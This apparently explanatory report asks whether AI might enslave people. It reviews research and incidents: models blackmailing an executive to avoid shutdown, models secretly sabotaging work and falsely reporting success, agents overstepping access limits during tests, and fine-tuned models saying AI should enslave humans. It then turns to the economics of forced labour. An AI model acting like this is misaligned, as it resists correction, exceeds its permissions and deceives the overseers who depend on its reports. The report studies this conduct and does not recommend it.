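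| Preserving people | That some of them survive | Containment, perhaps of only a few | Perhaps never |
| Getting attention or approval | Their responses | Slavery, if neither willing users nor imitations are enough | When an imitation satisfies the goal |

In the legal sense, Williamson's humanoids are closer to guardians than to masters, because they control people almost completely but do all the work themselves and take nothing from anyone.

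An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to release them or stop feeding them once it had better machines. Protection and preservation are the motives most likely to last, and neither requires people to work. If an AI did keep people under its control indefinitely, they would therefore be more likely to live like Minsky's pets than like plantation slaves.

Containment could also turn into slavery, as it would in the hypothetical reserve if the AI began to experiment on the inhabitants. An AI that had confined people because they were dangerous would already be guarding them, so making them work would take few extra resources. Governments have often put prisoners of war to work in this way.

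## What experiments show about the motives of AI models

Researchers have tested for such motives by asking AI models what they think, making them choose between outcomes, and watching what they do when given tools. If saying that an AI wants something means only that its behaviour reliably steers towards it, a single remark is poor evidence of a motive. A motive to rule people should appear across different tasks and wordings, and in actions as well as words.

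### Models that said AI should enslave people

The result most relevant to this report came from an experiment on computer code. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples had nothing to do with AI ruling people.

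The researchers then asked the model about other things. Their eight main questions included what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly, and what philosophical thoughts it had about humans and AIs. When asked about humans and AIs, the model once said that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them. Other answers praised dictators or recommended crimes.

About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to the eight questions were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. The researchers picked those questions partly because they drew striking answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers fixed in advance, its rate was about 6%. In the Nature version, a stronger model gave misaligned answers up to about 50% of the time. These figures count misaligned answers of every kind, so they do not show how often a model called for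 slavery.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same flawed code mostly did not either when the user had asked for it for a course on computer security. The change therefore depended both on the flaws in the code and on the assistant appearing to harm a user who trusted it. Betley and colleagues also tested a model trained to go along with harmful requests. It complied with more of them, but seldom volunteered anything like the answers above.

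### Why bad code changes other answers

The most common explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from the text they read. An assistant that secretly plants security flaws is more like a malicious character than a helpful one, so training a model to plant them pushes it towards acting like a malicious character in general.

Some evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity directly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of patterns in this activity that existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without the harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful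 fine-tuning strengthened patterns linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Fine-tuning on human-written documents containing such material did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same material did.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that the training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, the model has not only moved towards a villainous character but also partly lost the ability to maintain the character it is supposed to have.

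Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of an evil persona makes the effect seem more mysterious than it is. They collected 822 prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way and used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the training examples. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100. The closer a prompt was to the training examples, the more evil the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation. Without the harmful training, it was only −0.07.

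The format of the training examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, misaligned answers fell by about half on average. They also told ordinary models to act evil. Those models gave many evil answers, but on average these had almost no relation to distance from the training examples. So the fine-tuned models were not just behaving like models told to play a villain.

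The two accounts conflict over whether different kinds of harmful training change a model in the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds share a common core, whereas Li and colleagues found that the internal changes from training on code and on advice had little in common. In one test, they removed the pattern associated with misalignment in a code-trained model from a model trained on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Both accounts may still be partly right, because a model could imitate villains it has read about, but mainly on questions that resemble its training. Neither account requires the model to have acquired a plan to rule anyone.

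### A motive or an imitated villain

A fine-tuned model's answer that AI should enslave humanity is weaker evidence of belief than the same statement from a person, because the model's answers are much less stable than most people's beliefs. Li and colleagues added a few random fragments of text to the end of Betley's questions. This left the questions' meaning largely unchanged, but the evil scores for the same question varied by more than 50 points on average.

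A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of its motives, whether it admits to harmful ones or denies having them. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful data. Some described themselves as misaligned and endorsed their harmful answers. Others gave harmful answers just as readily but said they were aligned and rejected those answers when shown them.

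The range of answers also suggests imitation. A model that wanted to control people would have little reason to tell a stranger so, or to recommend petty crime in the next conversation, but a writer inventing an evil machine might well have it do both. Stories in which robots enslave people have been in print for over a century, so a model has many examples to imitate.

Imitation can be harmful, especially if the model has tools. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks. Standard safety training made them behave well in ordinary chats, but they still misbehaved when working as agents. The wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers gave the models documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad.

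A model playing a villain could do real damage if it had access to a bank account, whether or not it intended harm. Slavery, however, requires controlling people day after day. A role that a few stray characters of text can interrupt is poorly suited to that, although further training might make it more stable.

### Whether stories about hostile AI make AI hostile

If models imitate what they read, writing about evil machines could help to create them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training small language models from scratch. They changed the text used in pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text before developers train it to be a helpful assistant.

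They compared four versions. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI, including anything that mentioned fictional villains such as HAL 9000 and Skynet. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus AI-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems misbehaved in difficult situations in the third version's documents and behaved well in the fourth's.

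The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The extra documents covered situations from 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the rest to see whether what the model learned also applied to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

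| Pretraining text | Scenarios the extra documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate of misbehavior by six points in the scenarios they covered and did not raise it in the others. Each scenario had two options, so a model that picked at random would also have scored 50%, and the third version showed no clear preference for misbehaving overall. The stronger evidence that stories about hostile AI make models misbehave is that removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate. But the filter also removed much neutral text, so those stories may not have been the cause.

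Some of the difference survived after all four versions had gone through the same training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The version that had read about misbehaving AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

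Pretraining on good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned all four versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and every version became broadly misaligned. When they asked the version pretrained on examples of well-behaved AI what it would do as ruler of the world, it recommended "absolute censorship". Such pretraining may therefore improve a model's usual behaviour without making that behaviour hard to undo.

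These models were far weaker than the leading ones and could only choose between written options. Tice and colleagues could not test whether the models would act on those choices, and training was too expensive to repeat each run to see how much the results varied by chance.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave models tasks to carry out. In the best-known scenario, described in bdtechtalks' *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study*, a model controls an email account at a fictional company and has a harmless business goal. It learns from the emails that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

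The study covered 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The 96% figure comes from repeated runs of one scenario that the researchers had built to provoke blackmail, so it doesn't measure how often Claude blackmails people in normal use. The Jerusalem Post misreported it as misconduct in up to 96% of "tested scenarios".

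Critics usually say the scenario was contrived, because the model finds a secret, a deadline and the person responsible in a handful of emails. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic itself stressed that the tests limited the models' choices to push them towards certain actions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) makes a broader criticism, comparing research on scheming AI to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes.

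The models may also have suspected a test. When Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in about 55% of runs, compared with under 7% when it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was playing along with an obvious fiction. But the researchers only sorted the runs by what the model had written, so believing the situation was real may not have caused the difference.

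The criticism weakens the study as a forecast of what AI will do, but the study is still evidence of what these models could do. Some chose coercion when it was the easiest way to avoid replacement or protect a goal, as the instrumental argument predicts. However, they used the threat to try to stop one man from taking a single action, and did not try to keep him under their control or make him work for them.

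Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now traces the threats to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Anthropic also says that its newer models no longer make them. Anthropic's explanation fits the idea that the model was imitating a villain, but *Alignment Pretraining* supports it only modestly, because the extra documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect.

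The follow-up *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) shows that solving the old test did not solve the wider problem. The researchers searched for failures in simulated jobs, then ran the most revealing scenarios 20 times per model. In one, an AI company plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and the model working on the project has objected. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so that the procedure did nothing, and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted the change only when the fictional project leader asked directly.

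Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, secretly intervened once. None of the other ten models did so in 200 runs, but many of them blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team. In another scenario, a company founder uses an AI agent to mislead investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped him hide a suspicious payment in one run. In another, it warned the investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop.

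Many people would sympathize with the motives in these newer cases, such as protecting a model's ability to report on itself or exposing a fraud. The cases are still worrying because the models overrode the people they worked for. A much more powerful machine that did this could become like Williamson's humanoids, controlling people for reasons it considered good.

The rates deserve some caution because Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that would produce failures and tailored some of them to particular models. A low rate may only mean that they did not find the right scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did.

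### What kinds of power models prefer

Researchers have asked models about power more directly in experiments on preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented 23 language models with pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question several times and with the outcomes in both orders.

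From the answers, they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. They treated the value of an outcome x as a quantity that varies around an average μₓ with variance σₓ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ is the standard normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If the gap equals the square root below it, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

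This formula fitted the larger models' choices better than the smaller ones'. The largest models showed circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of cases. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the largest models named their most valued outcome more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have values in a meaningful sense.

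The researchers rated how much power each outcome would give an AI, separating coercive power, which depends on physical force, from other kinds. They then checked whether models tended to value the outcomes that would give them more power. Models had a moderate tendency to do so for non-coercive power, and it was no stronger in more capable models. For coercive power, the tendency reversed as models became more capable. Most of the strongest models clearly preferred outcomes that would give them less of it, though a few capable models still favoured it.

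Enslaving people would require coercive power, so these answers count against a motive to do it, if they reflect what the models would do. A liking for other kinds of power is less alarming, because it could just be a desire to get things done. But the same study found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, which could make an unwanted motive harder to correct. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

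It is doubtful whether these preferences are stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that trivial changes to the format of survey questions could shift the cultural values that models expressed. *Utility Engineering* accounts for the order of the answer options by averaging over both orders, so a model that always answers "A" is treated as indifferent. That is reasonable, but the average can also hide how much a single answer depends on the wording. The models also had no option to say that they had no preference.

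A model that consistently states a preference may still not act on it when working as an agent. A model trained to be polite, for example, will probably say that it dislikes physical force. The models in *Utility Engineering* are also old by the standards of December 2026, and the study does not show that the trend away from coercive power has continued in newer models.

### What models have done in real systems

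Real incidents don't rely on contrived fictional scenarios, although many of them began in tests. The clearest attempt to coerce someone involved an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Lynch and colleagues recount that a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected the agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. It tried to coerce him only to get its code accepted.

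Claude's attacks on outside organisations in the summer of 2026 began with exercises in which it was supposed to break into simulated computers. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the evaluators had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case from January. It then searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other activity for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This turned up nothing else as serious, but it could have missed bad behaviour that didn't involve going online.

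In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its general releases.

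On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world effects. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

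In these cases Claude mostly ignored limits that kept it from finishing a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to poor security, and partly to Claude's motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had similarly said that it did not believe an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had "dangerous coherent goals", but that it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete its work.

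This kind of misalignment could still matter for forced labour. An agent that will break into a server to finish a task might also threaten a worker who was preventing it from finishing. It would have no reason to keep control of the worker once the task was done, so a motive for slavery would require a task that never ends or one that constantly needs human labour.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models is low. It argues that the models are unlikely to be good at acting in secret, that the misalignment the company knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also lists ways it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes, or dangerous tendencies appearing suddenly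 as models grow.

Outside reviewers were less confident in the reasoning than in the conclusion. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or good motives. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

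In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had given METR much more non-public information this time, but the review covered how much AI was speeding up AI research, not any motives the models might have.

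No model in these studies or incidents has steadily sought to rule people. Some said that AI should rule people, others used threats or deception to get one specific thing, and most of the strongest models in *Utility Engineering* said they disliked physical force. To show a steady motive, a model would have to try to gain control over people in many unrelated tasks, try again after someone blocked it, and give up other goals to keep that control.

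The absence of such a model is evidence about current systems, because researchers have looked hard for misbehaviour and found plenty of other kinds. It is weaker evidence about more capable systems, which might hide a motive better or acquire one in later training. The experiments also had little chance of finding a practical motive for slavery. None put an agent in charge of workers it needed and could stop from leaving, then let it choose between paying them and forcing them to work.

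## When forced labour is worth having

No experiment has given an AI that choice, but landowners faced it for centuries, and economists have studied when they chose force. The economists' findings are relevant to the premise that enslaving people would serve a machine better than paying, replacing or ignoring them. To examine that premise alone, assume that the master already has secure power and wants as much work as possible at the least cost.

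### Free land and scarce workers

The best-known theory comes from Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). The economist wanted to explain why Russian peasants who were free before 1550 had become serfs a century later. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow was almost constantly at war and could not pay its armies out of taxes. It gave its soldiers land instead and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But Russia was also conquering better soil along the Volga, and peasants left for it in large numbers. Landowners competed for those who stayed, and rich magnates outbid the soldiers, so the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

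Domar's explanation is that land was plentiful and workers were scarce. If anyone can start a farm on free land, a hired hand will want at least what he could earn on his own. An employer who pays that much has nothing left over, so land brings in no income unless its owner also controls the people on it. Domar lists three elements, free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, and writes that "any two elements but never all three can exist simultaneously". The northern United States had free land and free farmers, and most farms there needed only a family to run them. Russia had free land and landowners who did not work, so its peasants could not stay free.

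The theory also implies that slavery can end by itself, in which case slaves, Domar wrote, "become free provided they stay poor". If the population grows until land is short, an extra worker adds little output, and wages fall towards subsistence, the cost of keeping a worker alive and able to work. A free worker then costs hardly more than a slave and is less trouble, so owning people becomes pointless.

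Domar argued that free workers' higher productivity doesn't by itself end slavery, because an owner also considers what each kind of worker costs. Suppose a free worker produces 30 a day and is paid 18, while a slave produces 20 and costs 5 to keep. Freeing the slave would add 10 to the owner's output but 13 to the owner's costs, so the owner keeps the slave. Better technology tends to raise both free workers' wages and their lead in productivity, so it can make slavery either more or less profitable. In the American South, the cotton gin made it much more profitable.

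Free land does not produce serfs on its own, since the northern United States had free land but no serfdom. A government must also be willing to stop workers from leaving, and Domar could not explain when a government would do this. This gap in his theory matters less for a machine whose power is secure, because it would not have to persuade a government.

### Why the Black Death did not bring serfdom back to the West

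The plague that reached Europe in the 1340s killed at least a third of the population and left plenty of empty land. By Domar's reasoning, landlords should have tightened their hold on the survivors. In much of Eastern Europe they eventually did, but in Western Europe serfdom kept declining. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was "of little value" here. He guessed that English landowners could not unite behind new restrictions because those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates.

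Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, explain how the same shortage of workers could have opposite effects. They start from the idea that force makes people accept work they would otherwise refuse. In their model, an employer offers a worker terms, and the worker accepts only if

a(wₕ − pₕ) + (1 − a)(wₗ − pₗ) − c(a) ≥ ū − g

Economists call this a participation constraint. Its terms are:

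- **a** is the worker's effort, measured as the probability that the work succeeds.
- **wₕ and pₕ** are the wage and the punishment if the work succeeds.
- **wₗ and pₗ** are the wage and the punishment if it fails.
- **c(a)** is what the effort costs the worker, for example in exhaustion.
- **ū** is the outside option, or what the worker would have after refusing the job or leaving it.
- **g** is the harm the employer can do to a worker who refuses. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call it "guns", but it also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts.

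The left side is what the worker can expect from staying, and the right side is what the worker can expect from leaving. If the outside option is worth 10 and the effort lowers the worker's payoff by 4, an employer without guns must offer an expected 14. If the employer can lower the payoff from leaving by 6, an expected 8 is enough.

An employer buys guns only as long as they save more money than they cost. In the model, they save money by reducing the bonus the employer pays when the work succeeds. Cutting the bonus by 1 saves 0.9 on average if the work succeeds nine times in ten, but only 0.5 if it succeeds half the time. Force is therefore worth more to an employer who wants hard work, because hard work succeeds more often. Employers use more force when the product is valuable and less when guns are expensive.

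Employers also use less coercion when workers have better outside options, even though it might seem to take more force to hold someone with somewhere better to go. Such workers are expensive to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort and pays fewer bonuses. It therefore gains less from using coercion to cut those bonuses.

In this model, a shortage of workers raises the price of what they produce, which encourages force, but it also improves their outside options, which discourages force. The result depends on which effect is stronger. After the Black Death, peasants in Western Europe could probably find better work elsewhere, especially in towns. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and when its population fell, Western buyers were eager for its farm products.

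The model also implies that the worker loses more from force than the employer gains. If slaves in the American South were very productive, that shows only that masters could make them work harder than they would have chosen to, not that slavery was efficient.

In the model, the employer sees whether the work succeeded but cannot dictate how hard someone tries, an assumption that fits an AI master badly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if the employer could dictate effort, the amount of force would depend only on what force costs, and no longer on the price of the product or the worker's outside option. An AI that watched every movement would come closer to dictating effort than any human overseer, so good outside options might protect its workers less than they protected peasants near a town.

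### Villages in Bohemia and plagues in Estonia

In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie tested Domar's theory that scarce labour leads to force by comparing 11,349 serf villages in 1757 Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. Comparisons between countries cannot settle the question because countries also differ in their laws and politics, whereas landlords across Bohemia had similar legal powers. Villages with more land per household owed their landlords more forced labour, as the theory predicts.

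Klein and Ogilvie's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* (2018), an account of research on 11,670 villages, reports that forced labour was higher where households had more land. In the three-quarters of villages with less than 12 hectares per household, 10% more land per household went with roughly 2% to 3% more forced labour by people without draught animals. For people with draught animals, the increase was 5% to 10% in most villages.

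The effect faded where land was most plentiful. Serfs there needed nearly all their time to feed themselves, so landlords could not demand more labour without starving them to death. After the Thirty Years War, some landlords temporarily excused badly depopulated villages from forced labour. Even a secure master can therefore take only the labour that workers don't need to keep themselves alive.

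The chance to work elsewhere helps workers only if the people who control that work let them in. Towns gave the serfs almost no protection. Only 3% to 4% of people in the Habsburg Empire, which included Bohemia, lived in towns of more than 5,000 inhabitants, and Bohemian townspeople used their privileges to keep rural competitors out of their trades.

A village with a lot of land might also have differed from its neighbours in other ways that led to more forced labour. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in a revised version of *Was Domar Right?*, reply that founding charters and custom had fixed the number and size of holdings, often for centuries, so landlords could not easily adjust them. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, avoids the problem by studying three plagues in Estonia between 1605 and 1712. The last killed an estimated 57% of the population, but it struck so unevenly that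 some estates lost nobody and others lost every serf. Where more people had died, landlords later demanded more days of work for the same amount of land. The serfs had few places to go, since the German-speaking landowners largely controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways.

Together, these studies are good evidence that scarcity makes things worse for workers who cannot leave. They also show how much landlords depended on one another. A landlord gained by luring away a neighbour's serfs, so the Bohemian state obliged landlords to send runaways back. A single machine master would have no rivals to lure its workers away, though rival machines might need a similar rule.

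### Work that needs care

Klein and colleagues report that Bohemian landlords gave serfs simple jobs that were easy to watch, and paid servants and labourers for work that took more care or skill. Forced labour was unpaid, but someone had to make sure that the serfs turned up and did not shirk.

The usual explanation for this pattern comes from Fenoaltea's *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), which distinguishes work that depends mainly on effort from work that depends mainly on care. Pain can make people work harder, but ordinary rewards are better at making them careful. The National Humanities Center explains that planters broke cultivation into simple tasks that field hands did in lockstep, under an overseer or driver who carried a whip. Anyone could see who had fallen behind. Carelessness is much harder to see, because it may come to light only when a machine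 breaks down weeks later, and a frightened worker has good reason to hide a mistake.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky add an explanation that does not rely on psychology. In their model, people who become more valuable to a master face more force, so they have a reason not to learn the master's particular work well, and perhaps even to damage the master's equipment.

Computer hardware needs careful maintenance, which is difficult to get from forced workers. A technician who fits a cooling pump badly can ruin equipment worth far more than a year's wages, and chip factories are even more delicate. Concentration camp prisoners assembled Germany's V-2 rockets in tunnels near Nordhausen during the Second World War, and some sabotaged their work even though the SS hanged people it suspected.

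But captives can do skilled work. The Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber while held in a prison design office. Engineers in these offices ate better than labourers in the camps and could hope for release. Roman masters let many skilled slaves keep some of their earnings and eventually buy their freedom. A master can therefore get careful work from captives, but it usually has to offer them something, which reduces what it saves by not paying wages. An AI with good sensors might also notice careless work sooner than a human overseer could, which would let it use punishment for a wider range of jobs.

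### A worked example

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that feeding a person costs 5 a day, guarding them costs 10, and a machine that does the same work costs m. Forced labour then costs 15 a day. If AI took over most of the guarding, the cost of guarding might fall to 1 and the total to 6.

| Cost of the machine (m) | Cost of guarding | Cost of forced labour | Cheaper choice |
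|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 15 | Forced labour |
| 8 | 10 | 15 | Machine |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | Forced labour |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | Machine |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | Machine |

Progress in AI makes forced labour more attractive by making captives cheaper to guard, but less attractive by making machines cheaper. Even if guarding cost nothing, captives would still need food. A machine can cost less than that food, and once it does, nobody gains from forcing people to do work the machine could do.

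The master could also pay people. Nobody will pay a person more than m for work that a machine does for m, so wages fall towards m as machines get cheaper. When m is 8, a free worker costs at most 8, much less than a forced worker with human guards costs. With AI guards, the master saves at most 2 a day by using force. If so many people want work that they accept 5.50, the master saves nothing by using force. Forced labour is worth having only if food and guarding together cost less than both the machine and the wage.

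Three complications make force less attractive than the table suggests. First, the table assumes that a forced worker does as much as a machine. In both rows where forced labour comes out ahead, it would lose its advantage if the worker did less than three-quarters as much, since 15 divided by 0.75 is 20 and 6 divided by 0.75 is 8.

Carelessness by forced workers can cost more than guarding them. If a resentful worker causes one extra breakdown every thousand days, and each costs 10,000 to repair, that adds 10 a day, raising the daily cost of forced labour with AI guards from 6 to 16.

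Finally, a master that enslaved all of humanity would also have to support children, the sick and the old. If each worker supported one other person, food would cost 10 per worker, and a machine that cost 8 would be cheaper than forced labour. A master could avoid this by taking only healthy adults and leaving everyone else alone, or by letting the others die, but neither would amount to enslaving humanity.

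Serfdom partly solves the problem of food, because serfs grow their own. Domar noted that Russian serfs survived, and even multiplied, while working for themselves half the time or less. But the land serfs use still has a cost, which would rise if machines had a better use for it.

### Comparative advantage

Some economists argue that people will always have something to sell to machines, however capable the machines become. The argument rests on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why countries trade. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than others would, even if they are worse at it.

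Suppose that in a day a machine can design 100 circuits or clean 10 rooms, while a person can design one circuit or clean five rooms. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to clean a room, it could design 10 circuits. The person could design only a fifth of a circuit in the time they take to clean a room. The two therefore produce more between them if the person does the cleaning.

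This shows that the person's work has some value, but that value may be too low to live on. The person saves half a day of machine time by cleaning five rooms. If a day of machine time costs 100, this work is worth up to 50. If machines become so plentiful that a day costs 8, the work is worth at most 4, which is not enough to buy food that costs 5. Barnett (2025) likewise argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that the principle is compatible with arbitrarily low wages. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which still have some uses but are far fewer than before the car.

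Comparative advantage also does not imply that a master would pay. A slaveholder with one slave and one machine would divide the work the same way, with the slave cleaning and the machine designing, and would keep the whole gain. The principle explains why even a far superior machine might find some use for people, but whether it would hire them or force them to work depends on the costs in the worked example.

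### What people would earn if AI could do all work

Economists disagree about how far m would fall. Several have studied artificial general intelligence (AGI), strictly defined as AI that can do every job a person can. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) therefore models output as depending on capital and on the sum of people and machines. Pay for human work rose to about 20 times subsistence in the industrial age because workers were the scarce input, but they stop being scarce as machines accumulate.

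Barnett shows the mechanism with a standard formula for output:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output, or aALᵃ⁻¹Kᵇ. Since a is below 1, the wage falls as L grows, and AI that can replace workers counts as more L. If a were 0.6 and nothing else changed, a hundredfold increase in labour would cut wages to about 16% of their old level. To cut them to a twentieth, labour would have to grow about 1,800-fold.

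In practice, AI would also help to build factories and invent better technology. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their model, wages may rise forever if there are always harder tasks that only people can do. If machines eventually do every task, wages collapse, and they may start to fall before then.

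Barnett expects technology to support wages for some time, perhaps many years after AGI arrives. But he thinks invention must eventually run into physical limits, while land and energy stay scarce. In January 2025 he put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a hundred, though he says these are guesses. He also points out that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

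In the past, subsistence put a floor under wages. If pay fell below it, people died, and the shortage of workers pushed pay up again. Barnett argues that this floor disappears when machines can replace the workers who died. In Domar's overcrowded society, employers pay free workers just enough to live. If Barnett is right, wages would fall to that level and then keep falling.

Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages in *We Won't be Missed*. In his model, computing power is scarce and people save some of it by working, so a worker earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them (m in the worked example). As computing power grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero, but total wages do not fall below their level before AGI.

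Restrepo supports this last claim by imagining that a small group of workers moves to a zone without AI and works as people did before AI. They would produce as much as they did then. If the economy already uses everyone efficiently, moving them cannot raise total output, so they must have been adding at least that much in the economy with AI. The argument depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone has to compete with AI for it, and total wages could fall. Restrepo thinks that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that people would in any case still own them and collect the rent.

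Full automation may also never arrive. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to Restrepo, describes an economy in which machines remain unable to do one essential physical task. Under a common formula for output, labour then keeps a fixed share of income, however much computing power there is. In the worked example's terms, m would be infinite for that task.

Optimistic wage forecasts are not a reason to worry less about forced labour. If people's work stays valuable, they earn more when they are free, but a master also has more to gain by taking their pay. A master has no reason to force anyone to do work that machines can do once wages fall below subsistence.

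The gain could still be too small to bother with. If machines earned a million times as much as people, taking everyone's wages would add one part in a million to the master's income. Restrepo writes that if half of all people stopped working in an AGI economy, "we would not be missed". Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a fixed cost, such as setting up a system of guards, makes force less likely.

A secure master also undermines the reassuring part of Restrepo's argument, because it might own all the land and energy. It could then get workers without using guards. Domar explained that even if Russian landowners had held all the land, they would still have had to pay well, because they competed for peasants. A single owner would have no competitors, so it could offer just enough to live on, and people would have to accept or starve.

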